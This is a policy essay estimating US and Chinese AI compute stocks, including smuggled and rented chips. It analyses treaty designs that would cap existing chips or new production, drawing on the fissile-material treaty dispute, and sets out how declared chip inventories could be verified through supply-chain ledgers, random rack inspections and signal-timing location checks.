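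CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, estimates that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*. Epoch AI's central estimate is close, at 466,000 chips. Many of these were Blackwells, which are faster than H100s, so Epoch AI converts the total to about 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk's estimate is lower, at 452,000 H100-equivalents, which corresponds to about 378,000 chips.

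Epoch AI estimated the amount of smuggled compute in two ways. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which together allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents went missing or were diverted. About half of that comes from one case, in which prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of hardware. Epoch AI then guesses what fraction of all smuggling becomes public, using a range of 10 to 80 percent and a central value of 25 percent, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

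The second method uses evidence from sellers inside China, where selling these chips is not a crime and dealers advertise openly. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI multiplies a range for the number of dealers by a range for how many chips each sells a year, from about 200 to 12,000. This gives about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 by the first method. Some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence, so the agreement between the two estimates is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent.

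Jacob Feldgoise, a CSET researcher whom Tavenner interviewed, compares smuggling to an iceberg and says it matters a lot whether 50 or 90 percent is under water. The true total is twice what investigators have found if half is hidden, and ten times as much if 90 percent is. A single new case can also change the estimates. ChinaTalk raised its central estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents when the Supermicro charges became public.

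### Owned in one country, rented from another

All these figures leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad, which American export rules generally allow. ChinaTalk estimates that they had access to about 1 million H100-equivalents this way, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. That is more than they got from Chinese factories, legal imports or smuggling. Much of it is in Southeast Asia, and the largest source of uncertainty is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

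Epoch AI credits rented chips to the cloud company, so it counts Oracle's chips in Johor as American even while a Chinese company trains models on them. Adding ChinaTalk's Chinese total to Epoch AI's American one would count those chips twice.

Estimates of the American lead differ in large part because some count the compute that companies own and others count the compute they can use. The seven American companies had 14 times as much compute as Chinese companies legally owned, or about 9 times as much when smuggled chips are added to the Chinese total. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could use 2.8 million H100-equivalents in all, including rented chips. The ratio falls to about 5 on that count, under the extreme assumption that all the rented chips belonged to the seven American companies.

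### Checking the total against electricity

Electricity data can help check estimates of total AI compute without relying on sales figures. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, or 1.1 kilowatts each. At about 1 kilowatt each, the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents would need about 20 gigawatts.

Comparing this with a year's consumption requires the average stock during 2025, not the December stock. If compute grew 3.3-fold over the year, it started at about 6 million H100-equivalents and averaged about 12 million. At full capacity, that average stock would draw about 12 gigawatts, or about 105 terawatt-hours over the year. Data centers typically draw 60 to 80 percent of their capacity, so actual consumption was likely between 60 and 85 terawatt-hours.

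Data centers of every kind used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency figure reported in Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). If Epoch AI's estimate of the number of AI chips is right, those chips used roughly a seventh of that total. This share is plausible, since data centers also run ordinary websites, storage and business software. But it is only a weak check on the estimate, because three times as many AI chips would still have used less electricity than the agency's total.

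The rule of 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent also works badly for Chinese hardware. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* entry describes a data center in Inner Mongolia with 170 megawatts of IT power and only 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.1 kilowatts each. The five largest American sites average 0.9 kilowatts. An analyst who measured Horinger's power and applied the American rate would estimate more than twice the compute it has.

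### How well each side's total is known

The American total is known more accurately than the Chinese total. Its largest part is estimated from the audited accounts of public companies, a method that came within about 7 percent when tested against Nvidia's disclosures. But the errors are large in absolute terms. The estimate for Google's TPUs alone ranges from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a gap larger than China's entire legal stock. In April 2026, according to its *Changelog* for chip owners, Epoch AI found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice. The correction removed about 1 million H100-equivalents, which was only 5 percent of the world total but nearly as much as all Chinese companies legally owned.

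China's total is uncertain by a factor of two or three, even before deciding what counts as Chinese. ChinaTalk's range for all the compute that Chinese companies can use is 1.8 million to 4.8 million. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on the compute that Chinese models need for training and serving users, also came out near 2.8 million. This supports the middle of the range, though ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude.

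A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a speech on a Chinese government website that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). That equals about 800,000 H100s if the figure counts 8-bit operations, or 1.6 million if it counts 16-bit operations, which an H100 performs half as fast. Because of this ambiguity, an official total is of little use to a rival until both sides agree on the unit.

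Even if Chinese companies could use 4.8 million H100-equivalents, the seven American companies owned more than three times as much, so the American lead is not in doubt. A treaty that fixed an exact ratio would need far better figures, some of which American companies hold. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute serves customers based in China, and none would say.

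## Should a limit cover existing chips, new chips or both?

A limit would probably have to cover both. At present rates of growth, a country that destroyed nine-tenths of its AI chips but kept buying new ones would be most of the way back to its old path within two years. A limit on new chips alone would have a more lasting effect, but each side would keep the chips it already has, and the United States has far more than China. A similar dispute over existing stocks has helped delay a treaty on the explosive material for nuclear weapons since the 1990s.

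### How a stock recovers

Every stock of chips obeys the same accounting rule:

next year's stock = this year's stock − retirements + additions

Additions are the chips a country makes or imports during the year, and retirements are all the chips it loses. Most chips are still too new to wear out, so the first examples leave out ageing.

Suppose a country has 100 chips and adds 200 in the first year and 600 in the second, so its stock triples each year, to 300 and then 900. If it loses 90 of its original 100 chips but production continues as planned, it will have 210 chips after one year, or 70 percent of what it would have had, and 810 after two years, or 90 percent. If production stops as well, it will still have only 10 chips after two years, about 1 percent of the 900 it would have had.

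The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, but growth seems to be slowing. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If additions keep to that pace, growth of the whole stock will also settle toward 2.5-fold a year, and the country in the example will get back to 64 percent of its old path after one year and 86 percent after two.

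A general formula covers losses of both kinds. Let L be the fraction of existing chips that the country loses, P the fraction of production it loses from then on, g the yearly growth factor and t the number of years:

share of the old path = (1 − P) + (P − L) ÷ gᵗ

The second term shrinks toward zero as the years pass, and what remains depends only on P. In the long run the loss of existing chips makes no difference, provided that growth continues. With g at 2.5, the formula gives these shares of the compute the country would otherwise have had:

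| What the country loses | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of existing chips | 64% | 86% | 94% |
| 90% of production | 46% | 24% | 16% |
| 90% of both | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 90% of existing chips and all production | 4% | 2% | under 1% |

For the first nine months, losing its existing chips hurts a country more than losing its production of new ones. After that, losing production is worse, because in nine months the country would have added as many chips as it owned at the start. A country that loses 90 percent of both has a tenth of the chips it would otherwise have had, but its stock still grows 2.5-fold a year.

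A country that loses 90 percent of its chips immediately falls back to where it was two and a half years earlier. A year later it is only about six months behind where it would have been, and after two years it is about two months behind.

### A model of attacks on data centers and factories

A model of military strikes on AI infrastructure, published in 2026, supports the same conclusion. It was built to test whether the United States or China could hold the other back by bombing data centers and chip factories. The results are also relevant to treaties, because an agreement that removed chips or closed factories would reduce the same stock of existing chips and flow of new ones.

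The model starts from a forecast of how much AI compute the world will have. China's share begins at about 14 percent, including smuggled and rented chips, and falls to 9 percent by the time of the attack because the modeler expects the United States to block some of the smuggling and renting. In the model, software also improves over time, and faster when researchers have more compute. The modeler then picks a milestone, such as the effective compute needed to train a superintelligence, and calculates how much later the attacked country reaches it.

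Destroying 50 to 90 percent of a country's existing compute hardly delays the milestone. Attacks on the leading chip factories in Taiwan and China, at their most effective, delay it nearly ten times as long, because most of the chips the country would have used don't exist yet. These attacks work best early and achieve much less once AI is obviously powerful, because by then the country has installed most of the chips it needs.

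Attacking data centers and factories together doesn't raise the peak delay much, but it keeps the attack effective for longer. The longest delays come when the attacker also destroys 90 percent of new compute every month, which is close to the case in the table where a country loses 90 percent of both existing and new compute. Even then, no attack in the last year before superintelligence delays it by more than three years.

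These results depend on the assumption that the attacked state keeps building at full speed. As the modeler acknowledges, private investors and insurers might well refuse to fund or insure more data centers after several dozen had been bombed. Unless the government then paid for them itself, losing the existing chips would matter much more than it does in the model.

An agreement would break the same assumption, because a government that signed a limit would be promising not to rebuild. The model is therefore a poor guide to how much delay a treaty would cause. It is better evidence that removing chips achieves little if nobody restrains the factories. *Refining MAIM*, an essay on deterrence by sabotage from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had earlier questioned whether sabotage could stop a rival's progress. It also objected that the conduct meant to trigger an attack was unclear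 and hard to monitor, though a treaty would at least have to specify that conduct.

### Giving the remaining chips to one project

A state that loses compute can also reallocate what remains. In one version of the model, the government gives the country's leading AI company 90% of the surviving chips and of every later delivery. The company stops serving customers and uses all its chips for research and development. This nearly cancels the delay from an attack on both data centers and factories. After an attack on the factories alone, the company can end up with more compute than it would have had in peacetime.

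The effect is so large because the leading developers use a small part of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If one American project had received 90 percent of the chips belonging to the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and SpaceX, it would have had about seven or eight times as much compute as OpenAI.

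Cutting national chip stocks could therefore speed up the most advanced project if it persuaded a government to pool its remaining chips. But pooling only moves chips between users, so hospitals, banks and advertisers would have fewer if the project took theirs.

Pooling may also become less useful. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a fifth of the world's compute and expand a third faster than the world total, which doubles their share in two and a half years and brings it to about 80 percent within five. By then a government would have few other chips left to pool, and a cut in the total would fall mostly on the leading developers. Epoch AI presents this as simple arithmetic, and the two companies may well run short of money or chips before reaching that share.

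CSIS expects China to take the same route without a treaty, gathering its chips into clusters of 100,000 or more so that at least one Chinese laboratory can come close to the American ones. On paper, China has enough chips to match OpenAI, but they are scattered. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's data center at Horinger has only 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

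### Limits on production

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposed agreements, only two of which cap chip production. They still think governments could halt production altogether if necessary, because so few companies can make the parts. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines.

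A production cap would also take effect quickly, because companies are already trying to buy more chips than the factories can make. CNAS (2026) reports that electricity was the most common limit on new AI data centers in 2024 and 2025, but that the supply of chips is now becoming the tightest one. Two years ago, a modest cap on chips might have had little effect on companies that were short of power.

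The effect of a cap depends on whether it stops chip production or only stops production from growing. The world bought about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025. If governments had frozen production at that rate, the total would still nearly triple, from 20 million at the end of 2025 to almost 60 million at the end of 2028. If additions instead kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the total would reach roughly 350 million.

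The effect of a limit also depends on its unit. A cap on the number of chips would let compute grow as chips got faster, and the average Nvidia chip sold in 2026 already does the work of nearly four H100s. A cap on spending would allow slower growth. Epoch AI estimates that the compute a dollar buys has historically grown about 30 percent a year, so the amount of compute added each year could still grow at that rate. A cap in H100-equivalents would avoid both problems, though it would need a rule for converting each new chip design.

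The installed stock would also keep growing for a while after factories stopped making chips. Epoch AI counts chips when their makers deliver them, but owners still have to install them. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of the year it took weeks. Depending on the average delay, between 4 and 8 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were not yet running. That is several times as many as Chinese companies legally owned. Negotiators would have to decide whether chips that have been delivered but not installed count as existing or new.

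A limit on new chips would have to count the chips a country buys as well as those it makes. The United States gets most of its AI chips from Taiwan, so a treaty that limited only domestic production would barely restrict it. China depends more on its own factories, so the same treaty would restrict it heavily.

A production limit simplifies the rest of an agreement by reducing the need to search for hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip goes straight into a monitored facility, inspectors have to search only once, when the agreement begins, instead of having to keep looking for diverted new chips.

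### Limits on the stock, and on both

An agreement could also limit the stock of chips without limiting production. If it had allowed each side 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, the seven American companies would have had to give up 10.7 million of their 15.7 million, while Chinese companies could have more than quadrupled their holdings.

The factories would still be running, however. Nvidia is expected to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and at that rate it would take less than six months to replace everything the Americans gave up. Each government would know that the other could return to its old level soon after leaving the treaty. The new chips would also need an owner in the meantime. If they went to third countries, American and Chinese companies could rent them there. If they went into warehouses, the warehouses would become the most important thing to inspect.

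A limit on both would allow only enough production to replace worn-out chips. If chips last five years on average, a stock of 5 million needs 1 million replacements a year. A state that left the agreement would have to restart idle factories before it could build quickly, which would give its rival more warning than a stock cap alone. The replacements would have to match the old chips in compute, because replacing each H100 with one newer chip could make the stock several times as powerful.

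*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* covers both existing and new chips, and it is one of the two proposals with a production cap. Member states would find existing chips and gather them into monitored facilities, then track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep a group of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside those facilities (16 H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025). The draft relies mainly on controlling how people use the chips, so members could hold large stocks as long as inspectors could see how the chips were used. A treaty to limit each side's total would also need to gather existing chips and track new ones, and it would have to set numerical limits for both.

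### Why ageing matters under a cap

While stocks grow this fast, retirements hardly matter. If chips last five years and additions grow 2.5-fold a year, the chips that retire this year are the ones that owners bought five years ago, equal to about 1 percent of this year's purchases. Under a cap, ageing eventually determines the size of the stock:

long-run stock = yearly additions × average life of a chip

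If an agreement froze chip purchases at the 2025 rate of 13 million a year, and chips lasted five years, the stock would level off at about 65 million. A complete halt would eventually reduce the stock to zero, but not gradually, because two-thirds of the chips that companies had bought by the end of 2025 were bought that year. If every chip lasted exactly five years, that two-thirds would all go out of use in 2030.

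Five years is only an example, and good evidence on the lifetime of AI chips is scarce. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts 460,904 of Nvidia's Hopper chips in known clusters and 41,208 of the older A100s, which it describes as a legacy fleet. These counts are weak evidence of how long an A100 works, since companies bought far more Hoppers in the first place. The index also covers only a small part of the 4 million Hoppers that Nvidia says it had sold outside China by October 2025.

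A treaty that halted chip production would probably keep existing chips in use longer. Owners often replace a working chip because a newer one does more with the same electricity, but they couldn't do that if there were no newer ones to buy. They could also run chips more gently or repair them with parts from broken ones. Data centers might therefore take much longer than five years to empty after production stops.

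### The treaty on bomb material

Diplomats have argued before about whether to limit existing stocks, new production or both. Nuclear weapons need fissile material, usually plutonium or highly enriched uranium. In 1993, at President Bill Clinton's suggestion, the UN General Assembly called for a verifiable ban on producing it for weapons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fissile Material Cutoff Treaty FMCT Fact Sheet* (2023). The task of negotiating the ban went to the Conference on Disarmament, a forum in Geneva.

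The Conference asked a Canadian ambassador, Gerald Shannon, to find out what its members wanted the treaty to cover. Members argued mainly over existing stocks, according to UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute. The word "cutoff" suggested a ban on future production only, but some states wanted a broader fissile material treaty that would also limit existing stockpiles. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Proposed Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty* explains that the 1995 compromise, known as the Shannon Mandate, let negotiations begin without settling the question, and states could still raise it during the talks.

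Pakistan has objected most persistently to a ban that covers only new production of fissile material. The EastWest Institute's *Pakistan's Stance on Fissile Material* explains that India has a larger stockpile, so such a ban would leave Pakistan permanently behind. India and most other states with nuclear weapons want a cutoff that ignores existing stockpiles, while several developing countries side with Pakistan on including them.

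The Conference works by consensus, so any of its 65 members can stop the talks, and Pakistan has withheld its support from the yearly work plan, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Pakistan outlines scope for FMCT* (2014). The United States later proposed a mandate that would have let negotiators consider existing stocks. Pakistan wanted the mandate to state explicitly that they would do so, and blocked the proposal along with China and Russia, as Arms Control Today reported.

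The stockpile dispute only partly explains the deadlock. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation oversimplifies when it blames Pakistan, with Chinese backing, for blocking discussion every year since 2000. According to Dawn's *Pakistan unlikely to drop opposition to FMCT talks*, the United States withdrew its support for the Shannon Mandate and changed its position on verification only in 2009. The Conference adopted a work plan that year but failed to start negotiating. Its members also disagreed about nuclear disarmament and weapons in space, and they were trying to settle all these subjects in one plan. Pakistan had agreed to negotiations in 1998 and told the Conference in 2005 that its position had not changed, according to UN Geneva (2005).

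Still, Pakistan's complaint would apply to any freeze between unequal rivals. The side with less has to promise never to catch up, while its rival gives up nothing it already owns. The Shannon Mandate left the question open, which only postponed the argument.

### China in Pakistan's place

China would be the state with the smaller stock in an AI agreement. The effect of a production limit on its position depends heavily on the size of the quota and on how long chips last. This table starts from the legal Chinese holdings and the seven American companies' holdings at the end of 2025, and shows the result after five years in millions of H100-equivalents:

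| Limit on each side | American companies | Chinese companies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new chips; old ones keep working | 15.7 | 1.1 | 14 to 1 |
| 1 million new a year; old ones keep working | 20.7 | 6.1 | 3.4 to 1 |
| 1 million new a year; each chip lasts five years | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1 to 1 |

A complete halt on new chips would keep the leader fourteen times ahead, as in the Pakistani case. Equal quotas for new chips would be far better for China. Huawei alone will probably make nearly 900,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, so China could almost fill its quota from domestic factories, while American companies would have to cut their purchases by more than 90 percent. Once the old American chips wore out, the two sides would be level. A gap in bomb material doesn't close this way, and Pakistan was right to treat it as permanent, because plutonium takes about 24,000 years to lose half its radioactivity.

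Americans raise the opposite objection. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) says the United States and its allies must stay ahead of China in AI. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, stress how much AI could add to a state's power, and from that point of view equal quotas would give up a lead the United States has already paid for. Even the draft agreement against superintelligence lists the loss of America's technological lead among its costs. An American negotiator who shared these worries would prefer a complete halt, and China would have the most reason to refuse one.

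A halt on new chips would give the United States a stronger position than it has now. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog post, estimates that America has ten times China's compute and that this gives it a lead of one or two years. The lead is that short because China's stock is growing too. If that stock grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach today's American level in about two and a half years. If neither side added chips, it would never reach that level, at least while the existing chips kept working.

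China might still prefer a halt over no agreement, because a halt would stop the absolute gap between the two countries' stocks from growing. Chinese companies raised their holdings from about 244,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2024 to more than 1.1 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI estimates relayed by *Weekly*, a chip-industry newsletter, yet their share of the world total fell. Even if both countries' stocks now grow at the same rate of 2.5-fold a year, the gap will grow from under 15 million H100-equivalents to about 36 million in the first year.

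China's choice would therefore depend largely on how it expected its own chip factories to progress. If it thought they would stay far behind, a halt would keep the gap from growing. If it expected to master extreme ultraviolet lithography in a few years, or to import millions of Nvidia chips before then, it would have good reason to wait and ask for a limit later, when it had more chips.

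## How could a declared chip inventory be checked?

A limit on compute could work only if each side declared how many chips it has and the other side believed the declaration. Inspectors could compare the declaration with the records of the few companies that make chip parts, open randomly chosen racks, and measure how long the chips take to respond to signals. These methods should expose a large error in the declaration, but they work much less well for finding chips that were never declared.

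### Deciding what to count

Negotiators would first have to choose a counting rule, which can change a total many times over. The H20, the slowed-down chip that Nvidia made for China, has about 15 percent of the H100's speed but more memory, 96 gigabytes against 80. Here is what the 1.5 million H20s that Chinese customers bought come to under three rules:

| Counting rule | 1.5 million H20s count as |
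|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.5 million chips |
| Processing speed | 224,000 H100s |
| Memory | 1.8 million H100s |

The H20 also shows how designers respond to a rule. The American limits were mainly on speed, so Nvidia cut speed and kept memory. The result was poor for training models but useful for running them, where memory often matters more. A treaty that capped speed alone would give every chip designer a reason to do the same. A cap on the number of chips would encourage bigger chips, and a cap on memory would encourage fast chips with little memory.

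*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft by Scher and colleagues, counts speed. It defines an H100-equivalent with a score called Total Processing Performance:

score = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H100 performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 990 × 16, or 15,840. It performs twice as many 8-bit operations, and 1,980 × 8 is also 15,840. Two governments would therefore get the same total even if they used different precisions, which avoids the ambiguity in China's official figure for its compute.

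Scher and colleagues acknowledge that memory matters in training but think it matters less than speed. Giving priority to speed is reasonable in a draft meant to stop large training runs, but it suits a limit on total compute less well, because the number of copies of a model that a country can run depends heavily on memory. A treaty could cap both total speed and total memory, since the draft already has each country list its chips by type and anyone could calculate both totals from that list.

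The rule also needs a lower limit, or inspectors would have to track individual chips. The draft covers any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together on a job. A building with eight-chip H100 servers would be covered once it had three of them.

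Scher and colleagues chose the cutoff of 16 H100s with training in mind. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations, the draft's threshold for monitoring training runs, and two years to perform 10²⁴, its threshold for banning them. For a limit on total compute, the number of exempt groups matters more. Ten thousand groups of 16 would hold 160,000 H100-equivalents, a seventh of what Chinese companies legally owned at the end of 2025. The draft forbids owners to break up clusters to get under the cutoff, but enforcing this rule would require detecting the breakups.

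A counting rule can be useful even if it is inaccurate. START I, the 1991 treaty that reduced American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, counted a bomber without long-range cruise missiles as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry. Both governments knew the count was too low, but they had agreed on the rule, and each could apply it to the other's bombers.

### The opening declaration

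Under the draft, each country would have 120 days to find its clusters, gather them into declared facilities and send a register to a joint technical body. The register would list the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them. Each country would update it at least every 90 days. Inspectors would need to be able to reach the chips, perhaps within 12 hours of landing at an international airport.

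If chips had to be gathered at fewer sites, large data centers could stay where they are, under private ownership, as long as inspectors could monitor them. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues want fewer sites partly because they would be easier to monitor, and partly because other countries could disable the chips more easily if their owner broke the agreement. A government that fears a surprise attack may see the ease of disabling its chips as a reason to refuse.

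The 120-day deadline looks tight. Scher and colleagues think authorities could locate the large data centers in days or weeks, but moving the smaller clusters could take longer if there is no room for them elsewhere. If Anyone Builds It, a website with another version of the draft, suggests a staged process. Countries would declare sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days, those with more than 10,000 in the next thirty, and smaller ones later. This would give inspectors time to prepare, but also give a dishonest government more time to hide its smaller sites.

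Earlier arms treaties included similar declarations. The naval powers that signed the Washington Treaty of 1922 listed their large warships and tonnage. Under START I, the two sides exchanged coordinates and site diagrams for all their declared strategic arms, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years. The treaty also kept long-range missiles away from space-launch sites, where they would have been harder to monitor. Scher and colleagues borrow this idea in asking countries to keep AI chips apart from ordinary computers, though according to the website's version, owners often mix the two and separating them may not be worth the trouble.

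The number of large sites seems manageable. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, while the 99 data centers listed by Epoch AI hold nearly half the world's AI compute. But inspectors could not examine every chip, because a register would cover millions of them, most owned by private companies. By comparison, START I limited each side to 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers, nearly all in military hands.

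### What a chip register gives away

A government might accept a count of its chips more readily than an inspection of what they do, because inspectors checking ownership need to know only what the chips are and where they are. To check a declared use, inspectors have to establish which models, data and code a developer ran, which brings them close to the developer's secrets. Baker and colleagues treat these three as the information that verification most needs to protect from theft.

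Counting chips could also start sooner than confirming their declared use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that inspectors could begin counting immediately if they were allowed into data centers, and would then set up security cameras to make sure the chips stayed there. Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies for confirming a declared use have yet to be built or tested.

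A register is still sensitive, because in a war it would serve as a list of targets. The two sides in START I kept the coordinates they exchanged classified. AI companies would probably want similar secrecy, since a full register would show competitors exactly how much compute each company had.

### A ledger of new chips

The world's AI compute is doubling about every seven months, so an initial register of chips would soon be out of date. The parties would also need to record each new chip in a ledger when it leaves the factory.

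A chip ledger is feasible because the supply chain is narrow, which would also make production easy to cap. TSMC made over 90 percent of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory. If all these companies reported their shipments, inspectors could compare one company's figures with another's.

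An H100 uses five stacks of memory. Suppose the memory makers report delivering 6 million stacks for H100s, but the packaging plants report only 1 million finished chips. Those chips account for 5 million stacks, which leaves 1 million stacks, enough for 200,000 more H100s. Some stacks are lost to manufacturing faults and others are waiting in warehouses, but the plants should be able to show inspectors both.

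Under START I, American inspectors kept a permanent watch at the gates of the Votkinsk missile plant in Russia. The equivalent for AI chips would be to monitor TSMC's factories, which raises the problem of Taiwan's status. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under an agreement that also involves the United States. They think a similar arrangement could cover chips.

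The ledger would have to track chips long after they leave the factory. According to CSIS, Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. TSMC would have known how many chips it had shipped, but its records would have listed the wrong customer. In 2025, CNAS proposed that the US government require a notice every time a controlled chip was exported, re-exported or sold to a new owner. Scher and colleagues' draft goes further by requiring countries to give 14 days' notice before moving chips, wait for approval and let inspectors watch the move.

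China's own factories are a bigger gap. Foreign companies' records can't show how many processors China makes for itself, so a rival would need inspectors inside Chinese plants. For now, sales of foreign memory provide a partial check, because Huawei depends on a stockpile of it and the sellers know roughly how much they sold. That check will weaken as China makes more of its own memory.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends concentrating on chips and their supply chain rather than trying to detect secret data centers. One reason is that developers are getting better at training a model across several sites, which would let many small data centers replace one large one. A ledger that recorded chips when they were made would still include the chips in those small data centers.

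### Balancing the books

With a register and a ledger, inspectors can work out how many chips a country ought to have:

expected stock = opening stock + additions − removals

Suppose a country declares 1 million chips in January. The ledger shows 300,000 more arriving over the year, and the country has certificates for 40,000 that it exported or destroyed. It should have 1,260,000 in December. If inspectors find 1,248,000, the country has to explain what happened to the other 12,000.

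The IAEA keeps similar accounts for uranium and plutonium, and it calls the gap between the recorded and measured amounts "material unaccounted for". Some gap is normal at a nuclear plant, because material sticks to pipes and every measurement has a margin of error, so a small theft can go unnoticed. Chips should be easier to account for, because they can be counted one by one. If each chip has a serial number, the accounts can also show which ones are missing. A few chips will always be in transit or at a repair shop, but the owner should be able to produce them within weeks.

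Removals are probably the easiest entries to fake. If a country wrote off a million chips a year and one in twenty still worked, it could collect 50,000 unrecorded working chips each year. The draft therefore counts a broken chip as working until the technical body certifies that it has been destroyed, and bans the resale of parts without permission.

A chip inventory can balance even if it omits chips from the start. If a government left 50,000 chips out of its opening register and nobody found them, a later count would still match the expected stock exactly. Investigators would have to reconstruct the opening stock from old sales records to catch the omission. Outsiders can't yet do that very well. Epoch AI could not attribute about a sixth of the compute sold by the end of 2025 to a named company or to China. Governments could demand fuller records from sellers, but records alone would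 not show where a smuggled chip had ended up.

### Checking racks at random

Inspectors can test a declared inventory by checking a random sample of racks. Suppose a company declares 1,000 racks and 20 of the entries are false. If inspectors check 140 racks at random, each false entry has an 86 percent chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that all 20 are left out is about 0.86²⁰, or 5 percent. The inspectors have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false entry, which is enough to justify a full search.

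The table shows the same calculation for other cases, assuming that each rack holds 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A rack is then equivalent to about 180 H100s, and a national stock of 5 million H100-equivalents fills about 28,000 racks.

| Racks declared | False entries | H100-equivalents in those racks | Racks to check for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 3,600 | 140 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 180 | 950 |
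| 28,000 | 560 | 100,000 | 150 |
| 28,000 | 28 | 5,000 | 2,840 |

The number of checks needed depends mostly on the share of entries that are false and hardly at all on the size of the stock. If 2 percent of a country's racks were wrongly declared, about 150 checks would probably find at least one of them, whether the country had 1,000 racks or 28,000. Sampling can therefore catch cheating large enough to affect the balance between two countries with relatively few checks. Finding a few missing racks would take many more, but they matter much less under a limit on the total.

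All this assumes that inspectors can recognize a false entry. Under a cap, a country would want its stock to look smaller than it is, so it might declare a rack of Blackwells as a rack of H100s. Inspectors would have to examine the chips as well as count the racks. They would also have to choose some racks in the building and look them up in the register, because checking only the listed racks would miss any that the owner had left out.

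Surprise is just as important, because owners who know when inspectors are coming can move incriminating hardware out beforehand. Rehman (2026) makes this objection in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* to a US bill that allows "periodic" audits of exported chips. Owners could also fill gaps in a building by borrowing racks from another site. The draft agreement bans rotating chips among sites to defeat monitoring, but inspectors would still do well to visit several sites on the same day and compare serial numbers.

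### Timing a signal

Inspecting chips in person is slow, so researchers have also proposed checking their locations remotely. GPS is poorly suited to this because satellite signals often can't get through a data center's walls and an owner could fake them, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* The leading alternative uses "landmark" servers at known locations. A landmark sends a signal to a chip, the chip sends back a reply that proves its identity, and the landmark measures the delay.

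Nothing travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a server in Malaysia sends a chip a message and gets a reply within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometers away and can't be in mainland China. An owner can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer without faking the chip's identity. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that timing replies doesn't reveal a chip's exact position or expose the data it is processing, which governments worried about secrecy may see as advantages.

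CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, assesses these methods in detail as ways to enforce US export controls. It finds that signal timing, backed by physical inspections to follow up leads, would be the most robust and feasible system. It rates video inspections, mail-in inspections and inventory software lower. It also predicts that signal timing will be cheaper than physical inspections in the long run, as the number of chips grows.

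CSET judges the cost "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* was more optimistic, and estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Even at many times that price, the system would cost very little compared with the chips, since $1 million bought only about 32 H100s in 2025. CSET has stronger reservations about how well the method works than about its cost, and it thinks these reservations have received too little attention.

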